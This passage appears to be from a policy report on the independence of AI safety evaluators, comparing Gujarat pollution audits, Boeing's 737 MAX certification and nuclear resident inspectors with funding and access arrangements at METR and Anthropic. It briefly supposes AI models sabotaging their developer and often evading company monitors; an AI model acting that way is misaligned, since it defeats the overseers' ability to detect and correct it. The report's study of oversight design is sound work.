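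The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited their influence, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They found no clear increase in the share of readings within the legal limits, and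 some auditors still reported suspiciously many results just below those limits.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. But each change probably needed the others. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, the business gained from a reputation for leniency could outweigh the risk of being caught in a recheck. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would be tempted to skip them, even if the factory hadn't chosen the auditor.

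*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, which agrees with the result from Gujarat. They also reported fewer when the audit team had been to that supplier before, and when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male. The study wasn't an experiment, and a factory might have fixed its problems before a team returned. Still, the result on repeat visits suggests that seconded reviewers may report fewer problems as they become familiar with a company.

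### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment gives AI companies and governments a good reason to change who chooses and pays evaluators. Its rechecks would be harder to copy, because an engineering college could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant by the same method, but no instrument measures the probability that a model will sabotage its developer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, keeps adding sources of variation to the result. With that much variation, two honest teams could reach different conclusions about the same model.

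A second team could still recheck part of the work by repeating a test on the same checkpoint, recounting incidents in a sample of transcripts, or finding out whether the first team had read the records it cited. But extending pay for accuracy to judgments about a model's motives or future risks would be a mistake, because an evaluator whose fee depended on agreeing with the second team would have a reason to guess what that team would conclude.

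Gujarat also had advantages that AI review lacks. It had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organizations can review the most capable AI models. A factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, but an AI company can usually decline a review. Gujarat's regulator also punished heavy polluters, so plants had a reason to clean up once the regulator could expect accurate reports. Making AI evaluators more honest would achieve less if nobody acted on their findings.

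The low price of audits in Gujarat was a sign that auditors weren't doing the work. In AI, the equivalent sign is often a lack of time, as when SecureBio had four days to test Astra. An evaluator that accepts so little time may be honest, but its name can make a brief test look like a full review.

### Who pays the AI evaluators?

METR relies on donations and reported in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it will do the most good. METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give it access to their models and free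 credits to run them.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of these credits. METR, with $71 million in new donations, could pay a bill of that size if it had to. But it can get access to unreleased models only from the companies, so it depends on them more for access than for money.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about direct payment, but people can also be influenced by friends, former colleagues and donors.

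The writer Kevin Bass claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays the claim without having checked it. Moskovitz says that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organizations Bass named, denies that the shares went to it. Even if Bass is right, this funding would put less pressure on METR than a fee that Anthropic could cancel. METR has also criticized Anthropic in public, most clearly when it concluded that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. Readers should still be able to find out from an evaluator whether its donors have a stake in a company it reviews.

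Staff ties are easier to establish. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and El Destape reports that METR also employs people who used to work at Anthropic. In late 2025 METR announced that it had hired Tom Cunningham, an economist whose last job was as a data scientist at OpenAI. People like these know how AI companies work, which makes them better reviewers. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees may own shares they can't sell yet. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove many of the most capable reviewers. It would be better to require reviewers to sell any shares they can, and to keep those who still have a stake in a company out of its reviews.

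The smaller evaluators have less money in reserve. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as part of a small group, mostly nonprofits, and reports that nobody has settled how to pay for the larger role AI companies now want them to play. A nonprofit whose donors can't fund a permanent team inside a developer may have to choose between taking the developer's money and leaving the work to a commercial firm.

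### Accenture's contract and the open letter

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, citing the importance and urgency of the task, but it said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", AFP reports.

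On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A Faculty reviewer who finds a serious fault at Anthropic will be criticizing one of her employer's business partners.

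Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that under the idea of independence Anthropic set out in October, evaluators should have no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could presumably survive losing Anthropic's business, but its size matters less than how much the managers responsible for the review would lose if they upset Anthropic. Arthur Andersen was also a large firm, and Koivula and Tlaie recall that it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

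Even if a contract meets the letter's condition on payment by promising the same fee whatever the reviewer finds, the reviewer may still expect a lenient report to help win the next contract. Audit firms in Gujarat had the same reason to build a reputation for leniency. An evaluator could meet all three of the letter's conditions even if the company under review had chosen it and could replace it the following year.

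Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Negotiations also covered what evaluators may publish. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would help protect trade secrets. But if it applied to a whole organization instead of individual employees, a small evaluator could have only one developer as a client, and would find it harder to stop working for that developer.

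### What METR gave up for access

METR's pilot study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows how an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms of the pilot and how they affected METR's work.

METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on the industry. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose in the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

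METR let companies leave the pilot without anyone announcing that they had taken part, as long as they hadn't yet approved the release of their information. It did this to protect its relationships with them. But if a company left because its results were bad, the public would see only the companies with better results. Readers couldn't correct for this because they wouldn't know that anyone had left.

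The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting them. It admits that its need for good working relationships influenced this choice too. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, although a customer or regulator might have found them very useful.

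METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful author might have done the same without pressure. But METR may not have held flattering claims to the same standard, and outsiders can't check this without the private reports.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its candor about these compromises makes the report more credible. It wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public in future assessments. Still, an evaluator that needs an invitation to return next year has to think about how its report will be received. METR took no payment from the companies and still faced this problem, so changing who pays evaluators wouldn't solve it.

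Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, CNBC reports. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

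### Changing who chooses and who pays

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was about $10 million to $50 million per company when they wrote. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. Companies may be more reluctant to give up control over who gets the money than to pay it.

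A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any single company, but they could still depend on the industry. If the companies controlled the fund's board, they could favor evaluators who were easy on all of them. In Gujarat, the factories had no say in the assignments, and the auditors were paid from funds raised for the study. Government funding would keep the companies out of the choice of evaluators, although a government that wanted its AI industry to move quickly might also prefer lenient ones.

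Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period. Rotation can keep a reviewer from growing too close to a company, but the old rules in Gujarat required it and false reports were still common. The factories chose each new auditor, so it had the same incentive as the last one.

An outside body could assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose them. It could assign an evaluator to each developer for a fixed term, perhaps two years, so that a new team wouldn't have to learn the company's systems for every review. A second organization could recheck a random sample of the evaluator's work. The developer could object to an evaluator, but only for a stated reason, such as poor security. Otherwise, it could keep refusing evaluators until it got the one it wanted.

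Independent outside review would need more qualified evaluators than there are now, and somebody would have to decide who qualified. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organizations control oversight, according to AFP. A small group of evaluators with similar training and the same donors might also make the same mistakes, even if no company influenced them.

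Disclosure is the easiest remedy to introduce, and it could improve a lot. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 reports on AI evaluations from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed each of nine items. The average score for how the evaluators were selected and paid was 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero on this item. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero. These scores measure only what was in the reports, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or hid its funding elsewhere.

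A common standard could make these disclosures routine. METR reports that its staff contributed to one called AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Evaluators know which terms cause trouble, so it makes sense for them to help write such a standard, but they shouldn't be the only judges of whether they meet it. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Factories in Gujarat openly paid their auditors, and the audits were still unreliable.

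Disclosure would help more if it covered how the company chose its reviewer as well as what it paid. A company could publish which evaluators it approached, what terms it offered them and why it turned any of them down. Without that information, readers can't tell whether it picked the best reviewer or the one who asked for the least.

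## What happened when Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX for the FAA?

American aircraft makers choose and pay many of the reviewers who approve their planes on the government's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, usually with good results, but the arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees made many of the safety findings for the plane, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

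The main source on the certification is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The committee report's statements about who knew what rest largely on Boeing and FAA documents, so they deserve more confidence than its judgments about motives. The committee studied only Boeing's delegated reviewers, so its findings may not hold for other manufacturers.

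### Why the FAA relies on manufacturers' engineers

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the FAA must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. An airliner requires more of these findings than the FAA has the staff to make, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product better. American law therefore lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified people outside the agency, and other countries' regulators do the same. Dessein's argument for letting a better-informed expert decide, even if the expert is slightly biased, applies here too.

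The FAA meant to delegate the review of designs that were well understood or carried little risk, and to review new and safety-critical ones itself. It remains responsible for the plane even when others do the review. In practice, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data cited by the House Transportation Committee.

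Delegation has coexisted with an excellent safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines made more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. The committee argues that this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record is still good evidence that delegation alone doesn't make flying dangerous, so the details of Boeing's arrangement matter.

### From the FAA's designees to Boeing's own unit

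The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to make findings for it. Many of them worked for the manufacturer, but each had a contact at the FAA who oversaw their certification work. In 2005 the FAA set up Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it took four years to introduce fully. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company to run a unit of its own employees who make the findings. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and because Boeing had long experience of delegated work, it could appoint them with little FAA involvement.

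| | Individual designee | Member of Boeing's ODA unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The FAA | Boeing |
| Who pays? | The reviewer's employer or client | Boeing |
| Who supervises? | An FAA contact oversees the certification work | Boeing managers, while the FAA oversees the unit |
| How does the reviewer reach the FAA? | Directly and regularly | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers |

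Boeing paid the engineers who did the reviews under both the earlier designee system and ODA, so pay can't explain any difference between the two. ODA changed who selected the reviewers and whom they dealt with. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed under ODA.

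ODA was partly meant to reduce the number of questions that Boeing's reviewers sent to FAA specialists, and Boeing managers and advisers now filtered those questions. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine the certification. According to the House Transportation Committee, JATR found that delegated reviewers could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only for technical discussion of how to show compliance, and concluded that this prevented them from raising concerns freely.

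JATR counted 24 engineers in that office, only six of them senior. That is more than 60 delegated reviewers for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had to do the certification work the FAA had kept. JATR found two technical staff assigned to each of Boeing's aircraft programs, some of them new engineers with little experience of judging whether a plane was fit to fly.

The FAA had seen signs of trouble before it certified the MAX. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, and it found that employees who should have represented the FAA had been representing the company. In a settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The two most senior people in its ODA unit also had to stop advocating for Boeing. The money was a weak deterrent for a company that made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when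 most of the violations occurred. The FAA could remove individual reviewers, but it rarely did, and one case against a designee under the old system had taken more than three years.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegated reviewers. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers of the MAX program knew about the survey but told committee staff that they didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem. The survey shows that pressure was common while the MAX was going through certification, but it can't show how many reviewers gave in.

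Some reviewers had conflicting jobs as well. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to prepare General Electric engines to pass tests and then conduct the same tests for the FAA.

### How MCAS got through certification

The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which caused stability problems in some conditions. To address these, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus, and it wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training.

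In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed how to describe the software. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside the company but to tell outsiders that it was an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had. A delegated reviewer agreed to the plan. Boeing later wrote to the House Transportation Committee that the staff had decided to keep the name MCAS, but it left out what they had decided to tell outsiders.

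This description mattered because the FAA scrutinized new and safety-critical systems more closely. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. A company can therefore influence who reviews a system by making it sound familiar.

The FAA had also delegated more of the project as a whole over time, from 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The committee takes these figures from a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, DOT OIG (2020). The final share was no higher than usual for an American manufacturer, and the count weighs trivial and vital tasks equally. JATR was more struck by the FAA's decision to let Boeing accept many of the certification plans, which set out how the company would show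 that the plane complied. It didn't think this was common at other companies.

Engineers also had to assess how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. The FAA requires a failure that could destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", meaning it happens less than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing rated false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", according to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). That rating depended on the pilots reacting quickly and correctly.

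Federal guidelines assumed pilots would react within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". No rule required the four delegated reviewers who knew about this test to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In 2015 a delegated reviewer asked whether MCAS could malfunction if one sensor failed. Boeing colleagues largely dismissed the concern, and the design did not change.

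Then, in March 2016, the two senior managers of the MAX program approved a redesign of MCAS to help the plane meet the rules on stalling, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS could now operate at low speeds and move the stabilizer by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, up from about 0.6. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

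In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble controlling the plane because MCAS kept activating. A delegated reviewer asked how airline pilots would cope if this happened to them. Boeing decided that there was "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, and nobody passed the concern to the FAA. Boeing also delivered most of the planes with a broken alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. One delegated reviewer knew about this fault in 2017 and didn't report it to the FAA either.

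The day before the first crash, a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air replaced one of the sensors on a MAX. On the next flight the new sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain didn't mention this step in the maintenance log. On October 29, 2018, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

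### Who knew that MCAS had become stronger?

The FAA's own test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected test flights they took part in. But their office didn't tell the FAA's other offices.

| Group | Its part in the MAX program | Did it know about the 2016 redesign before the Lion Air crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's program managers | Approved the redesign | Yes |
| FAA test pilots in Seattle | Checked how the plane handled | Yes |
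| The FAA office overseeing Boeing | Supervised the delegated work on MCAS | No |
| The FAA group responsible for pilot training | Agreed to remove MCAS from the manual | No |
| Airline pilots | Flew the plane | No, and most didn't know that MCAS existed |

The FAA staff deciding what pilots needed to know therefore lacked a fact that others at the agency had. The House Transportation Committee blames this partly on the FAA having no central authority over the whole certification. Boeing made the problem worse by failing to update its certification plans or notify the office that oversaw its delegated work.

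### Placement, information, late changes and overruling

As intended, working inside Boeing helped the reviewers find problems. They noticed that MCAS might depend too much on one sensor and might activate repeatedly, and both problems contributed to the crashes. An outsider might not have seen the test results that prompted the second concern. But the reviewers asked other Boeing employees about these concerns, and the matter ended when those colleagues reassured them. The company controlled the reviewers' careers, and MAX managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Going to the FAA after the company considered an objection closed would have taken courage.

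The rules made it easier for reviewers to stay silent, because they had no duty to report important safety information if it didn't show a breach of a specific requirement. The committee concedes that some reviewers who stayed silent broke no FAA regulation or guidance. Braver reviewers might have helped, but a duty to report serious concerns and a direct way to do so would have made it easier for even timid reviewers to speak up.

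The late redesign made MCAS stronger, so the reviewers' earlier assessment of the weaker version couldn't show that the new one was safe. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with adding new technology to an existing model. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If this can happen when a company follows the process, the process needs to change as well as the company.

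FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own engineers on several safety questions. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the House Transportation Committee about one case, from the certification of Boeing's earlier 787 Dreamliner. An FAA engineer proposed putting the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers didn't support him and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which approved the batteries without a container. After batteries on two planes failed in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and required a vented steel container. On the MAX, managers overruled specialists who thought debris from an exploding engine could cut the rudder cable.

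In an FAA survey of its aviation safety staff, completed in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure was interfering with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. A majority also said their immediate managers supported safety. Still, the cases of the batteries and the cable show that government reviewers can also be overruled in the company's favor. Those cases don't explain the approval of MCAS, because managers couldn't overrule specialists about a redesign that most of the specialists hadn't heard of.

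### Did delegation cause the crashes?

The case against delegation is strong. Boeing employees were responsible for reviewing the system that brought down both planes, and several of them knew things that should have worried the FAA. JATR thought FAA specialists would probably have recognized that MCAS could overpower other flight controls if they had known the details. The danger is easier to see after two crashes than it would have been in 2016, but the specialists would at least have had a chance to notice it.

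However, delegation doesn't explain some of the worst decisions. FAA employees agreed to take MCAS out of the manual. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, as the House Transportation Committee revealed at a hearing in December 2019. The FAA knew that MCAS was dangerous when it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and others had already done so.

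The FAA also lacked the capacity to do much more itself. An office with 24 engineers couldn't have repeated the work of 1,500 people, and the inspector general had warned in 2015 that oversight of delegated units often found paperwork errors instead of serious risks. The weakness was older than ODA. In 1980, when the FAA was still using the older system of designees, an expert panel found after the crash of a DC-10 that the agency relied on the manufacturer and usually gave its material only a "cursory review".

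Another explanation is that Boeing deceived the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency. The charge concerned what Boeing pilots had told the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A company can mislead government reviewers as well as its own employees who review on the FAA's behalf, and government reviewers may find it harder to notice because they don't work at the company.

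The two explanations overlap, because the way Boeing's unit worked was one reason the FAA lacked information. A reviewer worried about MCAS could have called an FAA specialist under the old system, but under ODA, Boeing managers stood between her and the FAA, which had too few people to notice that information was missing. The crashes are therefore better evidence against company-run delegation with a weak regulator than against delegation in general.

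Moving certification work to the government wouldn't be enough on its own. After two crashes led to the grounding of the MAX, the FAA itself ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions before letting the plane fly again. Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Later checks would not have been a good substitute either. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and rely more on audits afterwards. They argued that these audits would probably miss unsafe designs, and that any faults they found would be in planes already carrying passengers. The reorganization came too late to cause the MAX's problems, but the unions' objection applies equally to an AI review that starts only after release.

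### Judging the engineers instead of the plane

In *Trust and Technology* (2010), a study of how the FAA certifies aircraft, the sociologist John Downer gives a deeper reason for delegation than a shortage of staff. He argues that a regulator can't judge a complex plane directly, however good its rules are. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a test is enough like real flight or whether an assumption about pilots is reasonable. These decisions require tacit knowledge, which the people who design and test the plane are most likely to have. The regulator therefore has to judge whether those people are competent and honest, and trust their technical judgment if they are.

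An FAA official who had read only that a false activation of MCAS was a "major" hazard could have checked that Boeing had used the right categories and the recommended reaction time. Doubting the rating required asking whether real pilots would understand what was happening while several other alarms were going off. A test pilot who had struggled in the simulator was in a much better position to ask that.

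If Downer is right, ODA weakened the ability the FAA most needed, which was judging the reviewers. An FAA specialist who chose designees and spoke to them regularly could learn whose judgment to trust. This became harder once Boeing chose the reviewers and filtered their questions. The FAA could check that the unit followed its procedures, but it could learn little from this about whether a particular engineer would report bad news.

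But this argument can be used to excuse too much. An outsider with an accurate description of MCAS could have asked in 2016 why software that could push the nose down relied on one sensor. A wide range of aviation safety experts have criticized that choice since the crashes. Regulators may have to trust engineers on some points, but they can still insist on a full description and ask obvious questions about it.

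### The reforms and their results

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It restored the FAA's power to approve the people large manufacturers appoint to their ODA units, and protected those people's right to contact the FAA directly. A company may no longer interfere with their work, including by putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting duties. Congress also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the FAA to make full use of delegation.

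Other provisions deal with the technical failures. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings on a critical new feature. These rules would have applied directly to MCAS, but they might not cover a future danger unrelated to automatic controls or pilots' reactions.

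The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. But it was still unclear then whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing.

The 2020 act also created an expert panel to study Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the management of its delegated reviewers, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate against them. Although the law had forbidden pressure on the reviewers, managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel also found that senior managers' view of Boeing's safety culture didn't match what other employees described.

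By then another MAX had been in an accident. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. They did not record the removal. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and said ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

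The approved design was sound, but the factory hadn't built the plane to match it, so better design reviews would have made no difference. The accident is therefore a poor test of the 2020 reforms, though it does show that a serious weakness remained in the factory after the reforms to design review. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX planes Boeing could build and sending more inspectors to watch the work.

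The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. Each new plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with the FAA and Boeing taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production.

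Taking turns could also let the FAA compare its inspections with Boeing's. If Boeing regularly finds fewer faults in its weeks than the FAA finds in its own, something is probably wrong with Boeing's inspections. This resembles the random rechecks that improved pollution audits in Gujarat, except that Boeing knows which weeks are its own. The FAA would need to recheck some planes from Boeing's weeks without warning to learn what Boeing had missed.

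### What AI developers and regulators can learn

A government that wanted to delegate AI safety findings could copy most of the changes Congress made after the crashes. It could approve each reviewer and give her a direct contact at the regulator. It should also require her to report a serious danger even if no rule covers it. At Boeing, the simulator test that took more than 10 seconds broke no rule. An AI reviewer might similarly learn that a model can often evade the company's monitors, although no law limits how often it may do so.

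The developer also shouldn't be able to decide the depth of a review by how it labels the product. The lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels is sensible for a minor update, but a company could call a model a minor update even after giving it new training and powerful new tools, much as Boeing described MCAS as part of an older system. A regulator could instead require a fuller review whenever tests show a large gain in capability or the developer gives the model broader permissions.

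If a developer changes a model after the review, the parts of the safety case that depended on the old version should be reviewed again. With MCAS, somebody needed to ask whether the hazard assessment still held once the software could move the stabilizer four times as far. AI developers can make comparable changes in an afternoon by giving a model internet access or letting it work without approval at each step. They would need to tell the reviewer before the change takes effect, because it could cause harm before the next scheduled review.

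Information can fail to reach the people who need it in an AI company, as it did at the FAA. This happened to OpenAI's early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. A delegated reviewer who covered only one team's work could miss such a warning. Someone needs to see the findings about the model, its tools and its monitoring together, and have the authority to question all the teams.

Delegated review works only if the regulator has enough experts of its own. They must be able to recognize and investigate doubtful assumptions, though they don't have to repeat every test. If a government can't hire such people, the delegated reviewer's approval may reassure the public without adding much of a check.

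In one important respect, safety review is easier to delegate in aviation than in AI. An aviation reviewer usually compares a design with detailed standards that engineers have developed over decades. There is no comparable standard for how much deception or hacking ability is acceptable in an AI model, so a reviewer would have to rely more on her own judgment. Pressure from an employer can influence a judgment more easily than a measurement.

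Aviation also has far more experience to learn from than AI does. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that airliners became so reliable because manufacturers changed designs cautiously and learned from long service and past accidents. The MAX was dangerous partly because Boeing added an unfamiliar system to a familiar plane. AI companies replace their models within months, often with ones that can do things no earlier model could. A good record with the last model is therefore weaker evidence about the next one, which makes it harder for a regulator to decide whose judgment to trust.

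Mistakes with AI would also be harder to correct. After the second crash, the FAA and other regulators could ground every MAX until Boeing repaired it, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of an AI model.

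## How have resident inspectors worked in nuclear plants and banks?

Regulators of nuclear plants and large banks place their own employees inside the companies they oversee, which is nearly the reverse of the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. These inspectors see much of what the staff see, but the government pays them and decides their careers. These arrangements are the oldest tests of seconded review, and Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners. In the best-documented failures, the inspectors or their colleagues had seen signs of trouble but misunderstood them, told too few people about them, or took too long to act.

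### Why the nuclear regulator moved its inspectors in

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. In the mid-1970s its inspectors traveled to the plants from five regional offices. A working reactor typically got two visits a month, each lasting two or three days. Inspectors spent about a quarter of their time on site, so they relied heavily on the company's records.

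In June 1974 the US nuclear regulator began a two-year trial in which two inspectors lived near the four plant sites they covered between them. *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (Volgenau, 1977) then compared five ways of organizing inspections, with estimates for 1981.

| Option | Inspection office staff | Yearly cost | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from regional offices | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 |
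| Some inspectors living near clusters of plants | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at every site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 |
| Inspectors at operating plants day and night | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 |
| Full-time inspectors, plus one in every control room day and night | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 |

Volgenau recommended full-time inspectors at every site. For about 30% more money, the NRC would more than double its hours on site and do eight times as much direct observation and measurement. Covering nights would double the hours again. But little happens at a plant at night, and a highly qualified inspector would have trouble finding enough to do.

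He also warned that inspectors were most likely to lose their objectivity under this option. His plan therefore kept the regional specialists and added teams that would examine each plant about once a year, largely unannounced. The teams' findings would also show how well the residents were doing their jobs.

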